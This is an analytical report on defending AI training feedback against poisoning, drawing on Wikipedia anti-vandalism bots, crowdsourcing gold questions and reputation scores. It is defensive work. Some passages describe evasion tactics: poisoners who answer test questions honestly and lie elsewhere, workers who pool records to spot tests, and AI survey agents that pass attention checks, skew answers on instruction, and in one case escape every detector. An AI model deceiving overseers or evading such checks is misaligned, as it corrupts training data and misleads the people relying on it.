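ClueBot NG's documentation reports that the bot catches about 40% of vandalism at a false positive rate of 0.1%, its current setting, and 55% at 0.25%. The false positive rate here is the share of good edits that the bot wrongly flags. It is easy to misread 0.1% as the share of the bot's reverts that are mistakes, which is usually much larger and depends on how common vandalism is. If a share $b$ of all edits are bad, the classifier's recall is $r$ and its false positive rate is $f$, then

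$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism. At the stricter setting, the bot flags 2,000 of the bad edits and 95 good ones, so its precision is about 95%. The looser setting flags 750 more bad edits and about 140 more good ones.

Now suppose that only 100 of the 100,000 edits are bad. The stricter setting flags 40 bad edits and about 100 good ones, so precision falls to 29%. The classifier is as good as before, but most of the people whose edits it flags are innocent. At the looser setting, precision would be 18%.

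Sarabadani and colleagues checked a sample of 10,000 Wikidata edits and found only 17 cases of vandalism. Their classifier did very well, placing all 17 among the 100 edits with the highest scores, but a bot that reverted those 100 edits would have been wrong 83 times.

Figures from the Wikimedia Foundation's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* show the same effect on a large scale. Its staff wanted to highlight suspicious edits for human review on Wikipedias that lacked the two ORES models. They took edits from August 2024 onwards and picked a threshold for each language, so that the revert-risk model would flag about 15% of the edits that nobody reverted. These are the results for five of the languages, with precision and recall worked out from the Foundation's counts:

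| Wikipedia | Share of edits reverted | Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 12.7% | 0.88 | 57% | 36% |
| Malay | 7.6% | 0.94 | 30% | 14% |
| German | 4.0% | 0.56 | 80% | 18% |
| Esperanto | 0.8% | 0.35 | 68% | 3% |
| Urdu | 0.2% | 0.26 | 80% | 1% |

The model's recall was the same in German and Urdu, but about one in every five or six edits it flagged in German had been reverted, compared with about one in a hundred in Urdu. Some of the other flagged edits may be damage that nobody noticed, so true precision could be somewhat higher.

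A threshold that suits one community can also fail badly in another. The Wikimedia Foundation's Automoderator tool automatically reverts edits whose revert-risk score is high enough. Using data from Indonesian Wikipedia, staff estimated that a threshold of 0.87 would give an error rate of about 1%. The Foundation's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* tested that threshold on a week of edits to Simple English Wikipedia in January 2026. Automoderator would have reverted about 580 of 4,508 edits, whereas people and bots together had reverted 509. A staff member concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for that site. Administrators can set their own threshold between 0.85 and 1, and the Foundation recommends that they start high, for example at 0.99, and lower it as they check for mistakes.

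A test set can't show how often a bot errs in daily use, so the Wikimedia Foundation looks at how many of the bot's reverts other people undo. The longest record of this kind is in *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?*, a discussion opened by Samwalton9-WMF (2023). Editors undid about 16% of ClueBot NG's reverts in its early days and about 8% in June 2023. These figures only approximate the bot's error rate. The Foundation, which found an average of about 10% across several such bots, suspected that some vandals were restoring their own work. Some errors also go uncounted, because a newcomer whose good edit is reverted may leave, and then nobody undoes the mistake.

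Reverts also fell, from 1,500–2,500 a day in the early years to 150–200 in 2023. The bot's maintainer, Damian Zaremba, knew of no retraining or change to the thresholds. Vandalism may have become rarer, or other filters may have stopped more of it first. The server was also having problems, and one of the bot's processes had restarted 17,751 times in 96 days. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the old model was also missing more vandalism than before.

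### What a revert proves

People revert edits for many reasons, such as undoing their own mistakes or fighting over disputed articles. In an edit war, where two sides keep reverting each other, about half of the reverted edits may be good-faith attempts to repair the page. Trokhymovych and colleagues removed edit wars and self-reverts from their Wikidata examples, which eliminated 57.7% of the edits originally labeled "reverted".

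Reverts are a fairly good label once the obvious noise is removed. Sarabadani and colleagues read 100 reverted edits by people without trusted status and judged 68 to be vandalism, 24 to be damaging but well meant, and 8 to be fine. Of 100 unreverted edits by such users, only one was vandalism. But of 100 reverted edits by trusted users, 93 were fine and none was vandalism.

They therefore labelled an edit as vandalism only if someone had reverted it and its author was not a trusted user. This made the labels more accurate, but the classifier also received the editor's status as a feature, so it could score well in testing by learning the labelling rule. They acknowledged this problem, and their check of 10,000 edits was partly meant to rule it out.

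The 2025 Wikidata team had an experienced editor independently judge 1,000 edits. The editor was unsure about 245, which gives some idea of how often there is no clear answer, although the team deliberately chose edits from the whole range of scores. On the other 755, the new system again beat ORES, with an AUC of 0.932 against 0.885.

Another weakness of reverts, which matters more for poisoning, is that a false statement nobody notices counts as a good edit in the training data. The classifier learns that similar edits are safe, so it will tend to miss the careful attacks that human readers miss.

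### Newcomers and unregistered editors

When an edit is wrongly reverted, Wikipedia can lose the editor as well as the edit. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked in 2007 and then declined. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) argues that Wikipedia's own defences were partly responsible. As vandalism grew, editors wrote stricter rules and built faster tools to enforce them. These increasingly rejected well-meaning newcomers, who were then less likely to stay.

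This evidence about the bots is inconclusive, because people whose first edits get reverted may differ from other newcomers in ways that also make them more likely to leave, and because human patrollers used the tools too. Still, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) found a similar relationship between reverts and departures on hundreds of other wikis.

The classifiers are biased against unregistered users. In Trokhymovych and colleagues' test of the 2023 revert-risk model, people reverted edits by unregistered users 7.93 times as often as edits by registered ones. ORES, an older classifier, greatly exaggerated this difference, flagging edits by unregistered users 20.02 times as often. The 2023 model flagged them 9.54 times as often.

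The team kept the features that describe the editor. Removing them all would have reduced the ratio much further, to 3.08, but it would also have lowered precision at 75% recall from 28% to 20%, slightly worse than ORES. The team treated 7.93 as the ideal ratio, which assumes that human patrollers are fair to unregistered users. If patrollers revert these users too readily, a model that matches them has the same bias.

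The 2025 Wikidata work suggests that with better analysis of content, a classifier loses less accuracy by ignoring who made the edit. In 2017, Sarabadani and colleagues could build only a "marginally useful" classifier for Wikidata without information about the editor. The 2025 content-only version had an AUC of 0.876 and beat ORES, which used both content and editor information. It was also the fairest of the systems tested. The researchers still chose the version that used all the information, because it was more accurate.

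A biased classifier may also do less harm than these ratios suggest, because the harm depends on how patrollers would behave without it. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* found that an edit's chance of being reverted jumped at each score threshold for a visible flag, and that it jumped more for registered editors than for unregistered ones. A plausible reason is that patrollers already watched unregistered editors closely, so the flags mainly drew attention to bad edits by people they would otherwise have trusted. By several definitions, the flags made moderation fairer. This result applies to flags that a person acts on, not to bots that revert edits on their own.

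Another remedy is to help people avoid being reverted. Reference Check is a feature that prompts editors to add a source before they save new material. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* reports a randomised trial in which the feature cut the revert rate for new content by 8.6%. People who saw the prompt and then saved an edit were also 16% more likely to return and make an unreverted edit in their second month. The second figure may overstate the effect, because people put off by the prompt never saved an edit and so were left out of the comparison. The prompt also led to some additional bad edits with a reference, but the increase in good edits with a reference was several times larger.

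### Ratings that nobody reverts

Wikipedia edits are public, and readers can usually judge one by comparing the page before and after. Other people also have a reason to check them. A company stores its chatbot ratings privately, so other users can't see or undo them, and two honest people may disagree about the right answer. A developer who wants to train a classifier to catch poisoned ratings therefore needs a substitute for reverts.

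One candidate is whether a contribution survives. Researchers who studied Freebase, a database of facts that Google has since closed, assumed that a new statement was probably good if it was still there after four weeks. The developer of a coding assistant could check whether code that a user accepted is still in the project a month later, much as Cursor does to measure the quality of its edits. An approval is suspicious if the user deletes the code an hour later.

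An entry's survival on Freebase or Wikipedia is evidence of its quality because other people could have removed it. In a private project, however, the attacker decides what survives and can leave insecure code in place indefinitely. Survival is more credible evidence when the code ends up in a shared project where colleagues review each other's changes, although an assistant's developer may not be able to see what happens there. Most chatbot answers also produce nothing whose survival could be tracked.

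A developer could instead hire auditors to rate a sample of responses again without seeing the original ratings, and count a rating as overturned if the auditor disagrees. An overturned rating is a much worse label for poisoning than a revert is for vandalism. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that OpenAI's trained labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Suppose that auditors disagree with honest users equally often, and that 100 of 100,000 audited ratings are poisoned. Even if the auditors overturn all 100, they will also overturn about 27,000 honest ratings, so fewer than one in 250 overturned ratings will be poisoned. By comparison, 68 in 100 edits were vandalism in the Wikidata sample of reverted edits by people without trusted status.

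Auditors would do better on questions they can answer by looking something up or running code, such as whether a company was founded in 1998 or whether a piece of code checks a security certificate. Targeted poisoning often concerns this kind of claim. The number of audits needed would still be a problem. Sarabadani and colleagues estimated that a representative set of vandalism on Wikidata would take between 100,000 and a million hand-labelled edits, because vandalism there is so rare. A chatbot company could afford that, but it would spend most of the money checking honest ratings.

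A chatbot developer could save money by having its own staff poison a copy of the data and training the classifier on the results. That would supply as many bad examples as it wanted, but only of attacks the staff had thought of. Wikipedia's vandals are easier to catch, because most are bored or angry and make little effort to evade the classifiers. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products would study the filter and adapt. The 2025 Wikidata team published its code so that the community could inspect and improve the system, accepting that this could also help people design edits that slip through. A chatbot developer can keep its filter secret, but then outsiders cannot find the filter's mistakes.

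The distinction ORES draws between damage and bad faith would be worth copying. Whether a rating belongs in the training data depends on whether it would teach the model something false. The user's motives matter only when the developer decides what to do about the account. A user who sincerely believes a false medical claim should not lose their account for upvoting it, but the developer may still want to leave that vote out of the training data.

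The best threshold for removing ratings would probably be lower than a Wikipedia bot's, because users don't see their ratings being dropped and a popular chatbot can do without some honest ones. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 ratings are poisoned and that a filter performs as well as the revert-risk model does on German Wikipedia. It would remove 800 of the poisoned ratings along with about 14,850 honest ones. The remaining 200 poisoned ratings could still be enough for an attack, since Hillel and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with that many or fewer. An attacker who knew that 80% of the votes would be removed could also send five times as many. A filter like this makes an attack more expensive when each account costs money, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack fails.

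### Whose ratings the filter would discard

The 14,850 honest ratings would not come from a random sample of users. Wikipedia's newer classifiers became fairer by analysing the text of edits more accurately. A thumbs-up has almost no content to analyse, so the filter would have to rely on the prompt, the account's age and behaviour, and how far the vote differs from the votes expected of other users. The first two reveal more about the user than about the vote, and using the third means counting disagreement as evidence of poisoning.

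People who would look unusual by that standard include speakers of minority dialects, members of small religions, disabled people who need answers in a particular format, and specialists who know that a popular answer is wrong. An overall false positive rate can easily hide how many of their ratings a filter discards. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 honest ratings come from a minority with distinctive preferences. If a filter discards 30% of the minority's ratings and about 0.5% of everyone else's, its overall false positive rate is only about 2%. Yet the minority's share of the data falls from 5% to about 3.6%, and the discarded ratings are likely to be the ones where its preferences differ most from the majority's.

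The harm could also build up over time. A model tuned on the filtered data would serve these users slightly worse, so they would disagree with its answers more often, and the next version of the filter would score their votes as more suspicious. Some would stop rating answers or stop using the product. This resembles what Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues described on Wikipedia, but a newcomer there can see the revert, complain and have someone restore the edit. ClueBot NG has a page for reporting its mistakes. A chatbot user whose ratings the company ignores would not know to complain, because the rating button still works as it did before.

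Developers can measure part of this bias by comparing how often the filter flags honest users from different groups, as the Wikipedia researchers did for registered and unregistered editors. They will often know a user's language and country, but usually not their religion or whether they have a disability, so they may need volunteers who agree to share such details. They also need auditors from the groups being compared. If every auditor shares the majority's tastes, the audit will overturn the minority's votes and give the classifier labels that confirm its bias.

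Having a person check flagged ratings before discarding them would also help, and evidence from Wikipedia's flags suggests that human review can offset some of a classifier's bias. But it would be expensive, because at the 29% precision in the example above, where one contribution in a thousand is bad, reviewers would spend most of their time on ratings from honest people. They would also still have to decide whether an unusual preference was sincere.

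## Test questions with known answers

Crowdsourcing platforms avoid some of this difficulty by testing the worker instead of judging each answer. They mix in a few gold questions, which have known answers. A worker who gets too many wrong loses access to the job, and the customer can then discard all of that worker's labels, including those that nobody has checked.

### From entry quiz to hidden test

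Appen organises paid labelling work for AI developers, and its *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* explains how customers set up such tests. The customer picks some items from its own dataset, enters the right answers and gives a reason for each. New contributors start with a quiz of only these questions. Those who pass go on to real work, where more test questions appear at intervals the customer chooses. The software tracks each contributor's accuracy, and anyone who drops below the customer's minimum has to stop.

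Contributors normally see the right answer and the reason after each test question, so the tests also teach them the job. If the customer suspects that people are sharing answers, it can hide this feedback so that contributors don't learn which questions were tests. Contributors can contest a test question they think is unfair. If the customer corrects or disables the question, the software recalculates the scores, and people who failed because of it can return to work.

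An entry quiz alone won't catch people who start well and then stop trying. Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, gave 1,000 crowd workers a survey with seven open-ended questions. Among those who began with an acceptable answer and later gave a bad one, over 30% gave their first bad answer on the second question and about as many on the fourth. Questions that took more effort got worse answers.

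Good gold questions are expensive. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, say that each question needs an unambiguous answer and should look just like a real task, and that no worker should see it often enough to recognise it. The right answers should also be spread evenly over the options, or someone who always clicks the first one may pass. Experts usually write the answers, and the customer then pays workers to answer questions that add nothing to the dataset.

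Software can write some of the test questions. In *Programmatic Gold* (2011), David Oleson and colleagues at the platform CrowdFlower described how to generate many gold questions from a few that people had written. For example, a program could change the phone number in a business listing known to be correct, so any worker who approves the altered listing is wrong. Customers can aim such questions at the errors workers make most often and explain each error to the workers who miss it. For preference data, a program could insert a false date or a bug into a good response and ask contributors which version is better.

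### What a pass mark catches

Suppose a platform asks ten gold questions, each a choice between two responses, and requires eight right answers. A worker whose chance of getting each question right is $a$ passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k} a^k (1-a)^{10-k}$$

The table also gives the results for a test ten times as long with the same 80% pass mark.

| Worker | Accuracy on gold questions | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 80 of 100 |
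|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 5% | almost never |
| Reads half the questions and guesses the rest | 70% | 38% | 2% |
| Honest and careful | 90% | 93% | 99.9% |
| Careful, but lies about one subject that the test omits | 90% | 93% | 99.9% |

The short test removes nearly all the random clickers, but also 7% of the careful workers. The long test lets through far fewer random clickers and rejects far fewer careful workers. But it doesn't screen out the targeted poisoner, who gives the same answers as an honest worker and benefits just as much from the lower risk of failing by bad luck.

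A poisoner can still pass if the test includes questions on the chosen subject. If one of the ten questions is on that subject and the poisoner answers it falsely, they must get eight of the other nine right to pass, which happens 77% of the time. With two such questions they pass 43% of the time, and with three they always fail. A poisoner who suspects a test can also answer those questions truthfully and give false answers later.

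Screening can increase the poisoners' share of the workforce. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 690 are honest and careful, 300 click at random and 10 are targeted poisoners. After the ten-question quiz, about 642 honest workers, 16 clickers and 9 poisoners remain. The labels are much better overall, but the poisoners' share has risen from 1% to 1.4%. Gold questions work best against careless feedback, which is also the easiest kind of bad feedback to average out.

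### How much gold improves the labels

Real workers don't behave as neatly as the ones in the table. For *How Much Spam Can You Take?* (2011), Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff paid 33 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, to judge on a five-point scale how relevant web pages were to a search. They classed 55% as proper workers, who gave the right label 75% of the time. Another 21% appeared to answer at random, and 9% mostly repeated the same one or two labels. A further 9% seemed to answer some questions properly and guess the rest, perhaps to avoid detection, and were right 52% of the time. The last 6% tried but did poorly.

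Vuurens and colleagues then simulated a larger workforce to compare defences. In one defence, 30% of the questions were gold, workers had to get half of the gold questions right, and a majority vote settled each label. When half the workforce were spammers, the researchers' own methods, which look for suspicious patterns in the answers and compare workers with one another, were 9% more accurate than this defence. The researchers had designed both the simulation and the winning methods, and the gold questions might have worked better with a stricter pass mark. Still, a platform that relies on gold questions and majority votes shouldn't expect accurate labels when cheats are common.

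Gadiraju and colleagues included two simple attention checks in their survey, and 432 of the 1,000 workers failed at least one. Only 335 of the 568 who passed (59%) gave fully satisfactory answers to the rest of the survey. Most of the others had ignored instructions, such as a request for at least five keywords. Over 20% of the others were "smart deceivers", the researchers' term for workers who followed the format of a question without really answering it. For example, some wrote "one, two, three" when asked for keywords describing the tasks they liked.

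Some honest workers also failed the checks. A panel of experts reviewed the 665 workers who had not done everything properly and found that over 6% had given valid answers but failed a check. Vuurens and colleagues similarly complain that short tests reject good workers who have bad luck on a few questions.

### When workers compare notes

Gold questions are expensive, so a job might have 2,000 ordinary tasks and only 100 gold questions. The platform shows each ordinary task to a few people but has to show the same gold questions to many. Workers who pool records of what they have seen can therefore identify the questions that keep recurring and answer only those carefully. Checco and two colleagues introduced this attack in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018) and tested it further two years later.

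In their mathematical model of a job that size, a group had a more than 99.9% chance of recognising a given gold question once 50 workers had contributed. They then simulated the attack on the logs of two real labelling jobs that used a 70% pass mark. In the first job, with 336 workers, the cheats' average score on gold questions stayed above the pass mark, and in the easier conditions they needed only a fifth of the original time. In the second, with 230 workers, the cheats saved about half their time and their score fell by 4%.

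These simulations assumed that every worker took part. Checco and colleagues estimate that if only 10% did, the time saved would be negligible, because the group would see too few repeats before the job ended. The attack is therefore harder to organise than the headline results suggest.

Checco and colleagues ran a live experiment with 244 workers, giving some of them a tool that marked every gold question. Surprisingly, average accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, with no significant change in the time taken. Workers with the tool spent longer on the marked questions without neglecting the others. The researchers suggest that knowing where the tests were reduced the workers' stress. But the tool came from the people running the job, so the workers may have behaved better than they would with a tool of their own.

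The countermeasures were mostly disappointing. Raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% made them harder to identify, but would add about 54% to the cost of the job. Collecting more answers to each ordinary task had a limited effect. In another simulation, always serving the gold question that workers had seen least made no significant difference.

Checco and colleagues also discuss remedies they did not test. A platform could keep its workers longer, so fewer people take the entry quiz and gold questions repeat less often. Programmatic gold would be ideal if every question were new and looked different enough from the last, but their attack can link questions that differ only slightly. A platform could also look for people who spend much longer on gold than on other tasks, but this would catch some conscientious workers who recognise a test and slow down. Cheats could avoid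 detection by working on several tasks at once.

The workers in these studies wanted to save time, whereas a poisoner would use pooling to learn when it is safe to lie. A poisoner who runs many accounts can also collect the sightings alone.

### AI agents that pass the tests

Surveys use attention checks, which are similar to gold questions, such as an instruction to choose a particular option. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent to test whether these checks still work. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials across 20 kinds of check, a pass rate of 99.8% (Westwood, 2025, *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*). It used OpenAI's o4-mini, which is now well out of date, with a general prompt of about 500 words. When asked to do things that few people can, such as write code in the old programming language FORTRAN, it nearly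 always declined.

Westwood also showed that such an agent could be used for targeted poisoning. Without special instructions, it named China as America's main military rival in 86.3% of trials. Adding a sentence that told it never to be negative about China reduced this to 11.7%. In another test, an instruction to favour one party changed its answers about candidates but left its stated party allegiance about the same. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

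Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that passing a check is easier than staying undetected on a platform. They point out that established platforms verify devices, keep long-term records of each participant and look for coordinated behaviour, none of which Westwood's agent faced. One of the five authors works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) found little sign of AI agents so far. Two of the study's authors also work for Prolific.

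The best evidence on how common the agents are comes from a newer study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). It tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests separated the two groups well, but an ordinary attention check did not. These five measured how a respondent typed, used hidden instructions that only software would read, or set tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people. Together they flagged 2.4% of the people and every commercial agent that worked from simple instructions.

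Across seven survey platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed had probably pasted in text or looked up answers. When a person helped the agent ChatGPT Atlas, the tests flagged only 67% of attempts, although a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure.

An expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that the tests never detected. The agent cost $6.23 to run per survey, which paid participants $1, and it took almost three times as long as a person. Nobody could make a living this way, which Zhang and colleagues find somewhat reassuring, but a poisoner doesn't need to profit from each session. At the same price, 200 sessions would cost about $1,250, which a company might pay to have a popular chatbot recommend its product.

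### Gold questions for preference annotators

Many of the people who compare responses for AI developers are paid annotators, so gold questions should suit them better than they suit ordinary users. The main obstacle is that preferences often have no right answer. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. At that rate, if a platform used one labeller's ordinary choices as the gold answers and required eight matches out of ten, an equally careful colleague would pass only about 47% of the time.

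Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, look for comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. They use an existing reward model to predict the probability that a person would prefer one response over the other, and keep the pairs with probabilities furthest from 50%. Human experts can then remove any unsuitable pairs. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's predictions matched the recorded human choice for more than 90% of the pairs in the most extreme tenth.

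Researchers gave 90 annotators recruited through Prolific two kinds of test questions with certain answers. Gold questions looked like ordinary ones, while the others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", which makes the test easy to spot. The gold questions better separated annotators who were accurate on the rest of the work from those who were not.

Choosing gold questions this way favours easy comparisons, and Vuurens and colleagues had already warned that spammers answer carefully when a question looks easy enough to be a test. The method also relies on the existing reward model. If earlier poisoning had made that model confident about something false, annotators who knew better would fail the test and those who repeated the falsehood would pass, unless an expert noticed. A specialist could also fail for rejecting a popular mistake that the model had learned.

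Annotators may also adjust their effort to the test. Liu and colleagues analysed a contract that pays a bonus for passing. As the number of gold questions, $n$, grows, luck matters less, so a calculating annotator can drop the safety margin and work just hard enough to stay above the mark. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially with $n$. With an annotator who adjusts, it shrinks only in proportion to

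$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

They recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. A company could instead have an expert inspect a random sample of each annotator's work, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, found that this takes a lot of checking. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, they calculated how many items an expert must check to tell a fully committed annotator from one who guesses on some items. On three of four public datasets, the expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 items per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions, because most comparisons were close calls. The fourth contained mostly clear choices and needed far fewer checks.

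One proposal is to give annotators some items twice and check whether their answers match, which requires no known answer. This detects guessing, but a poisoner who gives the same false answer both times would pass.

There is little public evidence on how many annotators cheat. The golden-questions paper quotes a Reddit user who complained that others on Outlier, which pays people to help train AI models, "tried to cheat and scam the system". The user had reportedly earned almost $2,000 there, but one anonymous comment can't show how common cheating is. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites studies that put the share of noisy labels above 20% in many preference datasets, but that figure includes noise from fatigue and honest disagreement.

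Survey platforms draw on a similar workforce and give some idea of the problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker IDs, so the person doing the work may not be the one who passed the entry quiz. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Not all of them were necessarily using AI, but an annotator who asks a chatbot which response is better could easily pass a test made of clear-cut comparisons.

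### Could a chatbot test its own users?

No chatbot company appears to have published results from testing ordinary users with gold questions. Users would be harder to test than workers, who rate whatever the platform gives them. Chatbot users write their own prompts, so a comparison about something they never asked would obviously be a test. An attacker could answer it truthfully and go back to upvoting falsehoods. To hide the test, the company would have to answer the user's own question with a response whose quality it already knows.

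The simplest way to test a user's feedback is to give a deliberately wrong answer and see whether the user marks it down, but this is hard to justify. Paid annotators know that their job is to judge responses, but a user may act on a false answer about a medicine or a tax deadline. Testing a million users with ten planted answers each would require sending ten million answers that the company knew were wrong. If this became public, people would have good reason to distrust all the company's other answers.

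Showing two responses side by side, one with a planted error, would be less harmful because the user also sees the good one. Some users would still believe the wrong one. The company could point out the error as soon as the user votes, much as Appen shows its contributors the right answer. This would be more honest, but an attacker would also learn which votes were tests.

Most users also rate far too few responses to be tested this way. If one in twenty of the responses they rated were a test question, they would have to rate 200 responses to answer ten. An attacker who spread 200 votes over 200 accounts wouldn't answer ten on any of them either. Test questions would also be hard to reuse. Almost every chatbot response is worded differently, so one that appeared on two of the attacker's accounts would stand out.

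A company can avoid the deception by using answers that the chatbot gave in ordinary use. It could check users' votes on responses it can verify, such as sums, quotations from a document the user supplied, or code it can run. This is a version of the audit in the previous section, limited to questions with a definite answer and used to judge the contributor as well as the individual vote. An attacker can still raise their score by voting honestly on hundreds of easy sums.

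Test questions with known answers can cover some likely targets of poisoning, such as the financial news and insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, although news may change faster than anyone can write questions about it. There is no known answer to which of two decent brands a chatbot should recommend, how it should describe a politician, or whether a reply is too blunt.

If a subject has checkable answers and is an obvious target, a developer could score contributors on it separately instead of including a few questions about it in a general test. Suppose the developer shows each contributor five pairs of code samples and stops using the security-related votes of anyone who prefers the insecure version in three or more. An honest programmer who is right 90% of the time would fail less than 1% of the time, while an attacker who always favoured insecure code would always fail.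 This only works if the developer has guessed the subject in advance and the attacker doesn't recognise the test.

A company could also test people openly. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* reports that showing workers gold examples improved the accuracy of the boxes they drew around objects in images by 7%. A chatbot company might invite volunteers to rate some practice responses, explain their mistakes and then give them real responses to rate. Honest raters would probably improve, and nobody would receive a false answer without knowing it. But an attacker could also volunteer and learn from the practice which answers the company wanted.

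## Reputation scores built from a contributor's history

A chatbot company can also estimate how far to trust its users without testing them, by looking at how accurate their past ratings were. A reputation score is a number, computed from a user's history, that measures this trust. It lets the company use the ratings it could check to judge that user's other ratings, which it can't check.

### Turning a history into a number

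The simplest score is the share of a contributor's past work that proved good. This works badly for short histories. Someone with three good ratings out of three gets 100%, while someone with 90 out of 100 gets 90%, although the longer record is much stronger evidence. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. The two scores become 80% and 89%, and a newcomer with no history starts at 50%.

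People also change, so many systems give recent behaviour more weight. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), a theoretical study of how a source that sometimes lies can manage its reputation, uses a moving average of the kind found in online feedback systems. After each report, the score $r$ becomes

$$(1-\rho)\,r + \rho\,\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for an honest report and 0 for a detected lie, and $\rho$ sets how fast the score changes. With $\rho = 0.1$, a contributor who starts at 0.5 reaches 0.83 after ten honest reports. One detected lie then lowers the score to 0.74.

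An undetected lie leaves the score unchanged, so the score overstates a contributor's honesty whenever detection is imperfect. If a contributor lies one time in five and the company catches a quarter of the lies, the score settles at around 0.94, although the contributor is honest only 80% of the time.

A reputation score is only as reliable as the company's method of judging past contributions. On Wikipedia, later editors can provide that judgement unintentionally.

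### WikiTrust

Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, proposed judging authors by what happens to their edits. Authors gain reputation when later editors keep their work and lose it when later editors undo it. Nobody has to rate anybody. The system, which became known as WikiTrust, goes through Wikipedia's edits in the order people made them:

1. Every author starts with a reputation of 0.1, just above the minimum of zero. Unregistered authors stay at 0.1.
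2. When someone saves a new version of an article, the software looks back over as many as ten earlier versions and measures how much of the text that each one added is still there. Authors whose words survive gain reputation.
3. The software also checks whether each of the last three edits moved the article towards its present form. This gives credit for work that adds no text, such as reordering paragraphs or removing vandalism. It is also the only step that can lower a reputation.
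4. The software multiplies each gain or loss by $\log(1+R)$, where $R$ is the reputation of the person who saved the new version.

The third step uses a measure of distance, $d$, which is roughly the number of words that differ between two versions. An edit's quality is

$$\frac{d(\text{before}, \text{now}) - d(\text{after}, \text{now})}{d(\text{before}, \text{after})}$$

where "before" and "after" are the versions on either side of the edit. Suppose an author changes 100 words. If the next editor reverts the change, the quality is $(0-100)/100 = -1$. If the next editor's version is 90 words from the original and 20 from the author's, the quality is 0.7. A replaced word counts as half a word of difference, so an author who adds a paragraph still gets 0.5 if someone later rewrites all of it at the same length. Authors thus lose reputation for work that others reject, but not for work that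 others improve.

The logarithm in the fourth step limits the power of established editors. Someone with a reputation of 100 has about 48 times as much influence as a newcomer, although their reputation is 1,000 times higher. A vandal who reverts a respected author's work can lower that author's score only slightly, and loses reputation if somebody restores the text. On a site where people simply rate each other, a user can leave a malicious rating without penalty.

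To test the system, Adler and de Alfaro compared authors' reputations at the time of each edit with what later happened to the edit. On French Wikipedia, leaving out unregistered authors, 5.7% of edits (measured by words changed) were short-lived, meaning that later editors soon undid nearly all of the change. The figure was 23.9% for authors in the bottom fifth of the reputation scale, or 4.2 times the average. But these authors accounted for only 32.2% of the short-lived edits, so about two-thirds came from people with better reputations. Counting an author's past edits predicted almost as well whether new ones would last.

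Many of the contributors with low scores were competent newcomers. Adler and de Alfaro gave newcomers about the same score as proven offenders because offenders could otherwise escape a bad reputation by registering again.

*Detecting Wikipedia Vandalism using WikiTrust* (Adler, de Alfaro and Pye, 2010) describes a classifier that uses WikiTrust's data. On old edits, the classifier caught 83.5% of the vandalism and wrongly flagged about 8% of good edits, with a precision of 48.5%. Its most useful information was whether later editors had undone an edit. When it used only the information available when an edit was saved, it caught 77.1% of the vandalism and wrongly flagged 12.2% of good edits, and its precision fell to 36.9%.

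The second test left out authors' reputations because WikiTrust stored only current scores, which already reflected events after the edits in the test. Adler and colleagues reasonably expected better results with the scores included. Still, neither test shows how well an author's past predicts vandalism. The French results are better evidence of this.

WikiTrust also offered a browser add-on that highlighted doubtful text in yellow or orange, but its server had gone offline by 2017.

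### Approval rates on Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk uses a cruder score, the worker's approval rate. Customers approve or reject each piece of work, and workers get no pay for rejected work. Amazon does not show customers a worker's approval rate but lets them set a minimum, and many researchers use the default of 95%.

In the early 2010s, researchers gave a personality survey to 458 workers with approval rates above 95% and 236 with lower rates. Most of the surveys included three attention checks, one of which asked whether the worker had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. About one in six of the low-rated workers said they had. Only 2.6% of the highly rated workers failed a check, compared with 33.9% of the others, and the highly rated workers also gave more consistent answers to related questions. Adding attention checks to the highly rated workers' surveys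 made no measurable difference to the quality of their data, so approval rates were a better filter here than attention checks.

The researchers then tried to compare workers rated above 95% with workers rated below 90%. They recruited 537 of the first group in under two days but only about 30 of the second in ten days, even after raising the pay from 70 cents to a dollar. They had to drop the comparison. Among the highly rated workers, those who had completed more than 500 tasks gave better data than those who had completed fewer than 100.

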